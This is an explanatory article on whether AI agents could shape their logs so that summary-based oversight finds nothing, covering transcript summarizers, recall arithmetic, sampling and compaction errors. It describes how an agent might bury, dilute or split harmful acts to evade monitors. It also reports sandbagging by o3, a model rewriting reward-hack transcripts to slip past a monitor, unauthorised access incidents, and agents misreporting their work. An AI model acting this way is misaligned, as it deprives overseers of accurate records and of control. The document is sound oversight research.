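# Can AI agents shape their logs so that summary-based oversight finds nothing?

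## How people oversee AI agents through summaries of their logs

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, receives the result and chooses again, until it finishes the task or reaches a limit. Software called the scaffold supplies the model's tools, keeps the loop going and logs the agent's work as it happens. Developers, outside evaluators and companies that deploy agents use these logs to find out what an agent did.

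Few people read agents' logs in full because the logs have grown too long. Overseers read summaries written by another language model (a summarizer), or they use a system that searches many logs at once to answer a question such as "did any agent read private files?" Such a question is a log query, and a reply that nothing matched is a null answer. A null answer can be accurate about what the search found and still miss something that happened. An agent that expected this kind of review might try to cause a null answer. Whether it could succeed depends first on how people make, shorten and search the logs.

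### What a transcript contains

A transcript is the full record of one agent run. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by staff of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and several other evaluators, lists the usual contents. A transcript contains the instructions and messages given to the model, the model's replies and visible reasoning, its tool calls (requests to run a command or use another outside function), the results of those calls, timestamps, token counts and error codes. Some logs also contain events from the sandbox, the closed environment in which the agent runs, such as file operations and network requests. The action record is the part of the transcript that shows which commands ran and what they returned, without the agent's commentary.

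Several components contribute to this record. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, trace each part to the benchmark (the set of test tasks), the scaffold or the model. Instructions can come from all three, so it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what an agent saw. The agent writes its reasoning, its messages and the text of each command, while the operating system or website produces the reply. Kirgis and colleagues give special weight to the reasoning because it often shows intent before any action does, though it is also the part the agent controls most.

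### Why nobody reads it whole

Log length is measured in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. An English token averages about three quarters of a word. In 2025, when the research organisation Transluce released a log-reading tool named Docent, Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts* said that a single transcript could run to "hundreds of thousands of tokens". Coding agents now start sub-agents, which take over part of a job, and these sessions can total tens of millions of tokens, according to Meridian Labs' *Multi Agent*, a documentation page for another log-reading tool.

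Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, analysed one run in which an agent was asked to produce a machine-learning research paper. Its main process made 554 tool calls, launched sub-agents 79 times and received 57 messages from a human operator. It also went through eight compactions, in which a shortened version replaces the agent's earlier working history so that it can continue. The run generated almost 13 million tokens, 89 per cent of them in the sub-agents' work. A person reading 250 words a minute would need roughly 650 hours, or sixteen working weeks, to read that much text.

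People spend far less time than that on a run. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on twelve researchers and research engineers who use agents almost daily. Their runs lasted from under 30 minutes to over 19 hours. Most of them spent between half an hour and two hours making sense of a run afterwards, while some put the time at "2+ hr". All twelve had trouble working out what the agent had decided and why. Evaluators, who have many runs to review, are also short of time. NIST, the US standards agency to which CAISI belongs, judged it infeasible to check every transcript by hand for cheating, and CAISI used language models to review them.

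A person could ask the agent itself for a summary, but Suh and colleagues think that this solves only part of the problem. It works when people know what they want to retrieve, but much of the work is discovering what deserves attention. In their example, a researcher returns in the morning to a run in which the agent has narrowed six model families to two and adopted a scoring threshold that discards partly correct answers. The researcher would have to know about the threshold before thinking to ask about it.

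### From a record to an answer

Suppose a company runs several hundred agents overnight and asks in the morning whether any of them read private files. It can check only what the software recorded and somebody kept. Dubois and colleagues advise evaluators to load their logs into a structured database first, and describe removing incomplete runs and sensitive information in the process. In their worked example they kept only complete runs, 1,247 transcripts from four models. That is sensible for measuring ability, but it could be a mistake when checking for access to private files, since a run that opened such a file and then crashed would be removed before anyone looked. Dubois and colleagues say that what to remove depends on the goals of the analysis.

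The next step is to split the record into pieces, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Inspect Scout, a tool documented by Meridian Labs, splits an overlong conversation into segments of at most 80 per cent of the available window and applies the same question to each. Splitting affects some questions more than others. A tool timeout is visible in a single tool call, as Dubois and colleagues point out, but detecting an inconsistency may require the whole conversation.

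*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, summarizes its logs. A model turns each exchange, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of mixed text and images, into a structured summary of a few hundred tokens. The summary covers the user's intent, any real-world outcomes and details such as the languages in use. The longest exchanges shrink about a thousandfold, which leaves no room to describe most actions individually.

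Hundreds of summaries of this size fit into one context window, so Anthropic's system can merge them in a second pass. It writes a report on the overall pattern of use, usually for one user, with an analysis of potential harms, a harm grade and citations to representative exchanges. Scout instead uses fixed rules that depend on the type of answer. For a yes-or-no question, a "yes" from any segment makes the answer for the whole conversation "yes". Scout averages numerical scores and uses a model to combine written answers. Averaging can hide a rare event that the yes-or-no rule would have recorded, because low scores from other segments can offset a single high one.

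Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, the current documentation for Docent, includes an example in which a database query selects 100 transcripts, a model reads them one at a time, and a final model call receives all 100 results together. Because that final call works from the earlier readings, it can answer a new question only to the extent that those readings recorded the relevant facts. If nobody asked the model to list the files that an agent opened, the combined results may contain no file names to search.

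An overseer can avoid this by going back to the transcripts for each new question. Kirgis and colleagues address the objection that repeated readings of million-token runs by the best models can cost too much. They reply that evaluators run the full text through the reviewing model only a few times while refining the question, and that looking for one specific behaviour in a fixed text is far easier than carrying out the agent's task. This is persuasive for a planned study with a known question, but less so for a stream of new questions about everything a company's agents did last month, where reusing old summaries will always be cheaper.

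At Anthropic, according to Sumers and colleagues, human reviewers read the merged report at the end of the process. If they agreed that it pointed to a violation, they opened the cited exchanges and a random sample of others. This is a good check on alarms, but reviewers have no reason to open anything when a report raises no alarm. Staff separately compared individual summaries with the originals, and rated 96 per cent accurate enough and 98 per cent complete enough to judge harm, a standard that tolerated minor deficiencies. The comparison covered ordinary use and internal attack exercises, and the monitoring was meant to find people who misuse Claude. The comparison did not test cases where the agent itself had something to hide.

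### The tools and their state in 2026

The oldest of these systems was built for chat. *Clio* (2024) presented Anthropic's Clio tool in December 2024 as a way to learn how people use an AI assistant across millions of conversations without human reviewers reading them. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of Clio's privacy protections, describes how it works. A model extracts a short description of each conversation, usually the user's request, and leaves out personal details. The system groups similar descriptions, discards groups with few conversations (fewer than 50, for instance) or few users, and has a model grade each group's summary for leaked personal information. Discarding small groups protects privacy but also keeps one-off events out of the results, so Clio would be a poor tool for investigating a single private file. Sumers and colleagues similarly describe Clio as giving a broad view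 across many users, while their own two-pass method, hierarchical summarization, looks for harm in the activity of individual users. Anthropic applied hierarchical summarization to Claude's ability to operate a computer, which launched in October 2024. By February 2025 it was extending the method to cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Docent has changed more since 2025, when Transluce's *Welcome to Docent* described a set of tools to summarize, cluster and search agent transcripts. Transluce's *Search and Clustering* now carries a notice that the company no longer recommends that workflow as the primary one. Instead, the user's own coding agent writes an analysis plan, which is a script of database queries and model readings that the user can inspect and rerun. Users can also require that each reading wait for their approval. The script makes the search easier to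 audit, but the coding agent that words the questions is one more model between the overseer and the transcripts.

Inspect Scout, built by UK AISI and Meridian Labs, is the newest of the four. It was first released on 11 December 2025, gained automatic splitting of long transcripts on 16 March 2026 and reached version 0.4.31 on 6 May 2026 (Meridian Labs, 2026). Its basic unit is the scanner, a function that checks a transcript for one thing, either by matching text or by asking a model. Users can test a scanner against examples that people have labelled (Meridian Labs, *Inspect Scout*). NIST reports that CAISI helped to shape the tool's features, and the evaluation organisation METR uses it to look for reward hacking (gaming the score) and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) (METR, *Running Scout Scans*). Pilditch and colleagues studied their 13-million-token run with Transect, which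 builds on Scout and shows the findings on a timeline with links to the source.

A Scout scan that finds nothing covers only the parts of the log that its settings included, so readers need to know those settings to interpret the result. When a user turns on scanning by agent, Scout by default examines every level of sub-agent and rejoins the conversation across compactions. The user can instead limit the scan to the main agent, or to what followed the last compaction. In the run that Pilditch and colleagues studied, limiting the scan to the main agent would have left out the sub-agents' conversations, which contained nearly nine tenths of the tokens.

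### Four reasons for a null answer

When a log query comes back empty, the explanation is one of these:

1. The act did not happen.
2. The act happened, but nothing recorded it.
3. The record contains the act, but the summary dropped it.
4. The act is in the text that the system searched, but the query missed it.

The reply reads the same in every case. How much it should lower an overseer's suspicion depends on the search's recall, which is the share of real instances it finds.

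Gaps in logs are fairly common even when no agent is trying to hide anything. Pilditch and colleagues wrote a scanner to trace how agents in their run shared files, and it found 922 cases, across 131 agent sessions, in which one session opened a file that another had written. The scanner, which they call a prototype, did not parse every shell command or direct message. They would also have liked the surrounding software to log the results of reads, the versions of files and what sub-agents sent back. A negative result from such a scanner covers only the events it could parse, which are a subset of what the agents did.

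The same run shows how a summary can lose information. Pilditch and colleagues had a model give each of the main agent's 580 outputs one label for the kind of research activity it represented. The model labelled two outputs "hypothesising" and none "analysis design". The agent may have done very little of either, but a single label can't record other activities in the same output, and the researchers concluded that a missing label is "weak evidence that the behaviour was absent". The model labelled every output five times and gave the same label each time for 81.7 per cent of them, but it could have missed the same activity all five times.

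Dubois and colleagues found that a keyword search can miss clear refusals. Their agents were doing worse than expected on a set of cybersecurity tasks, and some seemed to be refusing parts of the work. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals, but when the researchers read transcripts themselves, they found clear refusals that contained no obvious keyword. For any scanner that reports only positive findings, they recommend reading a sample of the transcripts it didn't flag. Kirgis and colleagues also recommend designing the search to minimise misses when the target is rare and serious, such as an agent deleting a database, because people can weed out false alarms by hand.

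### Shaping, tampering and false reports

All of these losses can occur without any intent by the agent. In log shaping, the agent would deliberately choose how its real actions appear in an otherwise genuine record so that a later reader overlooks them. The worry is that an agent could bury, dilute, rephrase or split a harmful act until no summarizer mentions it.

Shaping a log differs from record tampering, in which the agent deletes, alters or falsifies the record itself, and from a false final report, in which the agent tells its user something that its own transcript contradicts. In the private file example, if the agent tampered with the record, the entry for the read is missing or wrong. If it only lied in its closing message, the entry is there, and anyone who compares the two will notice. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists misreported progress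 among the things that transcript analysis can reveal. If the agent shaped the log, the entry is complete and correct, and the closing message may be accurate too, so the failure is in what the summary reports.

Tampering and shaping need different remedies. A separate record that the agent cannot write to exposes tampering because it won't match the altered log. It does not by itself help against shaping, since both versions would contain the same true entry and someone would still have to find it. Compaction can blur the line between tampering and shaping. If the agent writes the shortened version of its own history and the software keeps nothing else, the agent's wording is the only record.

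### What an agent would need

To shape its log on purpose, an agent would first need to know that overseers read a summary of the log, and roughly what the summarizer looks for. Sumers and colleagues withhold the exact prompt of Anthropic's summarizer to reduce the risk of attacks on it. Withholding the prompt can keep its specific questions secret, but not the general method. Scout is open source and the documentation for both Scout and Docent is public, so a model's training data may well have included descriptions of them.

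The agent would also need a motive to commit the harmful act and to hide it. Models sometimes reason about how their evaluators will react. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should therefore get some wrong on purpose. The expected penalty gave o3 a motive to influence what its evaluators concluded, though through its test scores rather than its log.

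The condition that agents most clearly meet already is influence over the recorded text, since they write a large part of every transcript. Reviewing tools sometimes rely on that part alone. For example, one of Transect's scanners labels each sub-agent from the main agent's instructions to it, and Pilditch and colleagues warn that these may differ from what the sub-agent did. Scanners that use token counts or sandbox events depend much less on the agent's wording.

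The remaining requirement is skill. The agent would have to predict what a summarizer will omit, usually without ever seeing the summaries, and keep this up over hundreds or thousands of steps while still doing its job. It would also have to keep the plan out of its visible reasoning. In the physics case, o3 failed to do this, and the evaluators know about its intention because it wrote it down in the transcript.

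## What "nothing found" means in probabilities

Given a search's recall, probability theory can state how far a null answer should lower an overseer's suspicion that a run contains a violation.

### Recall as a product

A log query finds a violation only if the software recorded the act, the summarizer kept it, and the query matched what the summarizer kept. So

recall = P(recorded) × P(kept in summary, if recorded) × P(found by query, if kept).

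Each "if" restricts a factor to the cases that got through the earlier stages. This makes the formula exact even when the same cases are difficult at every stage. It also means that a developer estimating the last factor has to test the query on a summarizer's descriptions of acts, not on freshly written examples.

Suppose that the software records 98 per cent of violations, the summarizer keeps 80 per cent of those, and the query finds 90 per cent of what remains. These numbers are invented, like those in all the worked examples below. Recall is then 0.98 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.71, so the system misses 29 violations in 100, although no single stage looks bad. If agents then shape their logs so that the summarizer keeps only half as many violations as before, the middle factor falls to 0.40 and recall falls to 0.35. A test of the logging software or the query alone would show no change, because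 both still work as well as before.

Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, do the same arithmetic for lawsuits, where one side must search its files for documents to hand to the other. If a keyword search, a machine-learning classifier and a human reviewer each catch 70 per cent of the relevant documents that reach them, the whole process catches 34 per cent. Raising every stage to 85 per cent raises the total to 61 per cent, and then dropping the keyword search raises it to 72 per cent. Overseers of agents could likewise drop the summarizer and run the query on the full transcripts. With the numbers above, recall would rise to 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.88 if the query worked as well on long transcripts as on short summaries, which overseers would have to test.

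People are poor judges of how much of the relevant material they have found. Grossman and Cormack describe a 1985 study in which Blair and Maron had lawyers and paralegals search documents about a train accident until they believed they had at least 75 per cent of the relevant ones. On average they had 20 per cent. Of the documents they did retrieve, 79 per cent were relevant, and Grossman and Cormack think people often mistake this kind of accuracy for completeness. Language models match meaning better than keyword searches, so log queries may well find more than 20 per cent of the relevant entries. But the same cause of overconfidence applies to log queries, because searchers see only what a search returned.

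### What a null answer does to suspicion

Two error rates enter the calculation, and *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that watch other models for misbehaviour, defines both. The miss rate is the share of real violations that the monitor passes as harmless, which is one minus recall. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Bayes' rule combines them with the base rate, the share of runs that contain a violation:

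P(violation, given a null answer) = (base rate × miss rate) ÷ [(base rate × miss rate) + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false alarm rate)].

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 runs, 1 per cent contain a violation, and a search raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the clean runs.

| | Recall 0.71 | Recall 0.35, after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Violations found | about 71 | about 35 |
| Violations missed | about 29 | about 65 |
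| False alarms | 495 | 495 |
| Clean runs with a null answer | 9,405 | 9,405 |
| Chance that a run with a null answer hides a violation | 0.31% | 0.68% |

Before the search, a run picked at random had a 1 per cent chance of containing a violation. If the search finds nothing, that chance falls to 0.31 per cent without log shaping, but only to 0.68 per cent with it. Both figures are small because violations were rare to begin with, so a low percentage is weak evidence that the search works well. The number of missed cases, which more than doubles with shaping, is a better measure.

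In practice, overseers would see only the alarms, not this table. The total falls from 566 to 530, a change that chance could easily produce between one batch and the next. If staff investigated every alarm, they would confirm 35 violations instead of 71 and might reasonably conclude that the agents were behaving better.

Overseers usually don't know the base rate either, since measuring it requires a search whose recall is known. But when violations are rare, a null answer multiplies the overseer's earlier estimate of the probability of a violation by roughly the miss rate divided by one minus the false alarm rate, whatever the base rate. In the example, this factor is 0.31 without shaping and 0.68 with it. If recall dropped to 5 per cent, the same as the false alarm rate, the factor would be 1 and a null answer would leave the estimate unchanged.

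Overseers may also ask about a whole batch at once. Suppose staff have dismissed all the false alarms and report that none of the 10,000 runs contains a violation, when three do. If the search misses each one independently, the chance that it misses all three is under 3 per cent at the higher recall and 27 per cent at the lower. Assuming independence is optimistic if copies of one model produced all three runs, because copies that shape their logs in the same way could all get the same result. At the lower recall, the chance of missing all three would then stay close to the 65 per cent chance of missing one.

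### What a query cannot recover

Overseers might hope to make up for a poor summary by using a stronger model for the query. A theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, limits how far this can work. Let V stand for whether a violation happened, S for the summary and A for the answer to the query. If the query system sees only the summary, then

I(V; A) ≤ I(V; S).

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality means that processing the summary cannot add information about the violation. For the same reason, a summary cannot contain more information about the violation than the transcript it came from.

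Two agents could each fix a login bug, with one also opening a private file. If the summarizer writes "fixed the login bug and ran the tests" for both runs, no query system that reads only the summaries can tell them apart, however capable it is. The theorem doesn't limit recall itself, because overseers can catch every violation by flagging every run. But among runs with identical summaries, they can't catch a larger share of violations without flagging an equal share of clean runs.

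Mutual information also measures how much information overseers lose when agents shape their logs. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. In the 10,000-run example, the uncertainty about whether a given run contains a violation is 0.081 bits. The search's answer removes an average of 0.021 bits of this before shaping (about 26 per cent) and 0.006 bits afterwards (about 8 per cent). Halving the recall therefore removes roughly 70 per cent of the information the search gave overseers.

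The inequality holds only while the query system works from the summary alone. Overseers can avoid this limit by letting the system read the transcript or another record of the run.

### Reading a random sample in full

Reviewers can also check a null answer by reading randomly chosen transcripts in full. If they find no violations in n runs, the true violation rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, a result known as the rule of three. For 300 runs the bound is 1 per cent, because if 1 per cent of all runs contained a violation, the chance of drawing 300 clean ones would be 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent.

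This is a weak guarantee for a large batch, because one per cent of 10,000 runs is 100 violations, as many as the worked example contains. Overseers could sample only the runs that received a null answer, but to lower the bound to 0.31 per cent they would have to read nearly a thousand and find no violations. A sample of a thousand such runs would contain, on average, about three hidden violations at the higher recall and about seven after shaping, a difference too small for one sample to detect reliably.

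The rule also assumes that the reader would recognise a violation on seeing it. If the reader recognises only half of them, the bound doubles, so 300 apparently clean runs show only that the rate is below about 2 per cent. This assumption matters for long agent runs because, in practice, another model will have to read all 300, and someone has to measure that model's recall. Reading the full text recovers violations that a summarizer would have left out, but a shaped log may still hide a violation from a reader who has every word of it.

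Lawyers call a sample of the discarded documents an elusion sample. According to *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, reviewing this sample alone can overestimate recall. The article recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have already judged relevant or irrelevant. The table above illustrates the problem, because after shaping the search found barely a third of the violations, even though only 0.68 per cent of the runs with a null answer hide one.

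### Estimating misses from two searches

Ecologists who can't count every animal in an area catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. The same method can estimate how many violations two searches have both missed.

Suppose search A finds 30 violations, search B finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists. A found 18 of B's 24, which suggests that A's recall is 75 per cent. If A's 30 violations are 75 per cent of the total, the total is 40. The two searches found 36 different violations between them, so about 4 remain undetected.

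With counts this small the estimate is rough. *Hepatitis A surveillance*, which measures how many cases of the disease two reporting systems catch, uses a version called Chapman's formula that corrects for small samples:

N = (30 + 1)(24 + 1) ÷ (18 + 1) − 1 = 39.8.

The 95 per cent interval runs from about 34 to 45. The searches have found 36 violations, so the number that escaped both could be from none to about nine.

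The method estimates A's recall from B's list, so it works only if the violations that B finds are no easier for A to find than the rest. Disease registers often fail this condition. *Legionnaires' disease*, a study of reporting in the Belgian region of Wallonia, compared official notifications with a list from microbiologists who were also required to notify cases. A patient on one list was therefore more likely to be on the other. Such overlap makes the estimated total too low, so the registers seem more complete than they are.

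Log shaping can produce an extreme version of the same error. Suppose there are 30 more violations, but the agents shaped their logs so that no summary mentions them, and both searches read only summaries. Search A still finds 30 violations and search B still finds 24, with 18 on both lists. The estimated total stays at 40 when the true total is 70, so the overseers believe they have found 90 per cent of the violations when they have found 51 per cent. The overlap doesn't reveal the error because both lists lack the extra 30 violations.

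Epidemiologists usually address this by adding another source. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of such studies, recommends at least three, because assessing the dependence between any number of sources requires one additional source. Even so, *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a Norwegian comparison of injury registers, repeats a warning that nobody can directly test whether sources are independent or whether every case is equally easy to catch. The Wallonia researchers would have preferred a third source, but two of the candidates would have depended on the lists they already had. A third search of the same agent summaries would have the same problem.

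Giving the searches different material would be better. Anthropic ran one of its monitors on records of real incidents in which its models had attacked outside systems. In the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, the monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50 per cent when it could not. In another incident, it flagged the run only because the model had noticed the harm and described it. A search of the reasoning and a search of the actions alone would therefore tend to miss different violations, so their overlap would be more informative. The estimate would still leave out any violation that appeared in neither the reasoning nor the record of actions.

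### Test cases and agents that adapt

The most direct way to measure recall is to plant known violations among the logs and count how many the search reports. This method doesn't require the two searches to be independent. It can also test every step from recording to answer if the tester stages real actions in a sandbox instead of pasting text into a finished log.

Anthropic did something similar with the monitor that watches its models during training. In a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes running the monitor on known reward hacks and on datasets that had previously caused models to misbehave more broadly. The monitor reliably detected all the datasets. It detected about 90 per cent of the reward hacks often enough that staff would have rated them a severe issue had they appeared in training. The misses were concentrated in a few kinds of hack, such as doing only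 the part of a task that would be graded.

When recall varies this much by kind, an average over test cases can overstate how many violations the summarizer will keep if an agent can choose the form its violations take. Suppose a violation can take five forms in a record, and the summarizer keeps them 95, 95, 90, 80 and 40 per cent of the time. A tester who plants equal numbers of each will measure 80 per cent on average, the figure in the first example. An agent that has learned which form the summarizer drops most often will use only that one, and the summarizer will keep 40 per cent of its violations. This produces the halving assumed earlier without any change in the summarizer. Recall will fall less if the agent knows less or its task allows only some of the forms.

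The same risk report gives some evidence on adaptation. Mythos Preview rewrote transcripts of reliably detected hacks to make detection less likely. None fell below the severity threshold after one attempt, but about 40 per cent did after repeated attempts with access to the monitor's reasoning. Anthropic considers the repeated setting unrealistically adversarial because it does not train its models against this monitor, so they do not get such feedback.

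That point is fair for training, and the single attempt is closer to the situation of an agent that never sees its overseers' summaries. But even one attempt lowered detection rates by 1 to 60 per cent. The hacks stayed above the threshold because the test concerned behaviour that would recur in training, where a monitor can miss many instances and still catch enough to raise the alarm. The same fall in detection would matter more for a single harmful act in deployment, because the monitor would have only one chance to catch it.

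Overseers can also measure a monitor's recall on violations that came to light some other way. OpenAI compared its monitor of internal coding agents with what its employees had noticed, and said that the monitor had flagged every case they reported. The monitor covers more than 99.9 per cent of the traffic, according to IT Brief UK. But the comparison is an easy test of recall, because an act conspicuous enough for a busy colleague to notice is probably conspicuous to a monitor as well. Disease registers overstate their completeness for the same reason, when the sources being compared tend to pick up the same cases.

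Still, recall on undisguised cases is a rough upper limit on recall against an agent that adapts. If a search finds only 60 per cent of planted violations that nobody tried to hide, its owners have no reason to expect it to find more when an agent adapts to avoid detection. They learn about the weakness before relying on the system, and they can use the missed cases to work out what to repair. The limit is only rough because testers can plant cases that are stranger or harder than real ones.

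A defender of these tests could add that an agent must plan to adapt, and that it may reveal the plan in its visible reasoning, as o3 did in the physics case. This helps only if the plan appears there and the search covers that reasoning. On balance, a good test result is strong evidence only that a search finds violations like those in the test, though a poor result is strong evidence against the search.

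### Reporting a null answer

A search can miss an incident because it leaves out the relevant records, as happened at Anthropic in 2026. On 30 July Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and had found three incidents of unauthorised access to outside organisations. For the remaining runs, the result was in effect "nothing found". But the agentic search Anthropic had used to find the relevant transcripts quickly had missed a set of them. Staff came across this set in August while gathering records for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. According to Anthropic, Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions in any of the four incidents.

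Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is a much stronger null result than July's because it covers far more transcripts, but its recall is harder to judge. Finding all four known incidents is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a recall as low as 47 per cent, since 0.47⁴ is about 0.05. That calculation also treats the four as a random sample of incidents, although Anthropic knew about them before the wider search. None of the four involved concealment, so the result supports a claim about open break-ins much better than a claim about hidden ones.

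Overseers who report a null answer can make it informative by stating four things along with it:

- **Records covered:** how many runs the search included, from which systems and dates, and whether it read transcripts or summaries.
- **Records missing:** crashed runs, deleted or partial logs, and sub-agents outside the search's settings.
- **Measured recall:** the share of test cases found, with the number of cases, since 9 out of 10 is much weaker evidence than 90 out of 100.
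- **The kind of case:** what the test violations were, whether they were planted or accidental, and whether anyone had tried to disguise them.

For the company that wants to know whether its agents read private files, the report might state that the search covered the full transcripts of 9,400 out of 10,000 runs and found nothing, and that the other 600 runs crashed and left partial logs. It might add that the search found 54 of 60 undisguised file reads planted as a test. A reader could then work out that the probability that a run contains an undisguised read falls to about a tenth of its earlier value for each searched run and is unchanged for each crashed run. If this probability was the same for both groups before the search, the 600 crashed runs account for nearly two fifths of the remaining risk.

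## What summaries leave out when nobody is hiding anything

Summarizers leave out a lot even when agents have nothing to hide, so an overseer who notices a gap needs to know how often the same kind of gap appears in those cases.

### What coding agents report about their own work

When a coding agent finishes a task, it usually sends its user a closing message about what it did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares these messages with the tool calls that the software logged. The data come from SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. The agents made 355,942 tool calls, and about 83 per cent of the sessions came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

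A language model split each closing message into claims. If a claim named a file or command, software matched it to the first logged action on that file or command, and a model judged most of the remaining claims. The omission rate, the share of a session's actions that no claim matched, averaged 90.6 per cent over 5,115 sessions.

Much of this follows from how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, and each claim could match only one action. A four-claim report on a 59-action session is therefore counted as omitting at least 93 per cent of the actions, even if one claim is "updated all the config files" and covers a dozen edits. The measure also gives opening a file the same weight as deleting one. It is a poor guide to how often agents leave out something their users needed to know.

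The researchers' other measure avoids the one-match rule. They gave a model only the closing message and asked it to list the actions the message implied, in six broad categories such as reading, writing and running commands. They scored each list from 0 to 1 on how well it matched the log, and the average score was 0.20. They told the model not to add steps that a competent agent would probably have taken, so an experienced developer might do better.

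The omission rate was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so omissions were not a useful sign of problems.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also compared the reports with the plans that agents had stated as they worked. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log. Part of this pattern is built into the measure, because when every planned step appears in the log in the planned order, a report can't match the plan better than it matches the log. The sessions that departed furthest from the plan are better evidence, and in those the typical report did match the plan more closely than the log. The comparison covers only the kinds of action and their order, and the researchers say that it does not show intent, even though the pattern could look like a cover-up.

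The study has no reliable figure for false claims. The model found no supporting action for 35.3 per cent of claims, but when the researchers checked 99 of its verdicts by hand, they agreed with only 56 per cent. They found support for 36 of those claims, while the model had found support for 66. Since most of the model's errors favoured the agents, the researchers treat 35.3 per cent as a lower bound and draw no conclusions from it. The hand-checked share can't be applied to all reports either, because the sample came from claims that the matching software couldn't place.

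In one clear case, an agent reported "All tests pass" after a session in which it read and searched files but never ran a test. In another, an agent reported creating a pull request (a proposal to merge code), though its log contains no command that would create one. The researchers think the agents may well have believed what they wrote. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that even a report on a successful task can misdescribe what the agent observed.

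### A killed command that became a result

Errors in a compaction summary can do more damage than errors in a closing message, because the agent keeps working from the summary. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (Tamba, 2026) documents one such error in Claude Code. The system killed a command that had timed out, but the summary recorded the command's partial output as a confirmed result, and the agent accepted it in later sessions without checking.

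A post on Daniel Vaughan's blog, also titled *Compaction as Epistemic Failure*, discusses the paper and describes one case. A long-running script printed lines about two iterations, A1 and A2, before the system killed it with exit code 143. The compaction summary recorded A1 and A2 as complete, but the script's output file contained no successful entries and eleven HTTP 400 errors, which a web server returns when it rejects a request as invalid. A later session running Claude Opus 4.6 inherited the summary's claim from a session that had run Opus 4.7.

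An overseer who searched this summary for failed jobs would find none, although the exit code and the output file both pointed to the failure. The summarizer had treated text on the screen as saved results, and nothing in the case suggests a motive. The evidence is thin. According to the blog, Tamba bases the paper on four instances from a single 48-hour workflow and makes no claim about how common the error is. The blog also names the wrong author for another paper, so its details deserve some caution.

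*Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) describes a controlled test for a similar error, which gives a model a tool call that has already failed and then checks whether its final report includes a result the model never received.

Errors in a summary can cause later work to fail. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traces 35 failed agent runs back to the action that caused each failure. In 29 of them, the agent was carrying out a specific entry in a compaction summary. No earlier output supported 22 of those entries, and three contradicted the output. These runs were chosen because they failed, so the figures don't give a general error rate for summaries, but they show that agents act on unsupported entries as if they were facts.

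A summary can also keep a fact and change its meaning. In a case from *Slipstream* (2026), an agent had finished editing one file and was supposed to leave a second file alone. The summary shortened this to an instruction to remove a function "from everywhere". The agent did so, and the code broke. An overseer who read only the summary would conclude that the agent had followed its instructions.

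*CompAct-Bench* (2026) measures the overall effect of compaction on tasks that agents had completed without it. Success fell to 68.5 per cent with the best summarizing model and to 56.7 per cent on average.

### ConstraintRot and the loss of rules

Compaction can also remove the rules an agent is supposed to follow. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measures this with a benchmark called ConstraintRot and reports that violations rose from 0 to 30 per cent after compaction.

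In each test, the agent receives a rule, such as never to send email outside the company, then a series of harmless tasks, and finally a request it can fulfil only by breaking the rule. Software checks the agent's final tool call for the forbidden effect, such as an outside address in the recipient field. Chen ran each of the nine tests three times on seven models, with the full history in view and again after a model had compressed it into a short summary.

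In the paper's tests, agents with their full history never broke a rule in 189 episodes. After compaction, they broke the rule in 30 per cent of another 189 episodes, with rates ranging from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Agents that never received the rule took the forbidden action 47 per cent of the time, so compaction removed much of the rule's effect but not all of it.

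Agents broke rules mainly when the summary had left them out. Chen had three models decide by majority vote whether the rule had survived in 81 of the compacted histories. Agents broke the rule in none of the 18 histories where it had survived, and in 40 per cent of the 63 where it was missing. The judging was imperfect, because one of the three models labelled every rule missing, but a simple keyword check gave much the same split.

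Chen set a tight limit on summary length, so 30 per cent is a poor estimate for compaction that allows longer summaries. As the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that included the rule fell from 88 to 23 per cent. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules particular to one organisation, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for safety rules that models often follow unprompted.

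*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in a simpler test. The researchers asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30. The summary had dropped the instruction to wait in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37 per cent). It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the instruction survived (8 per cent).

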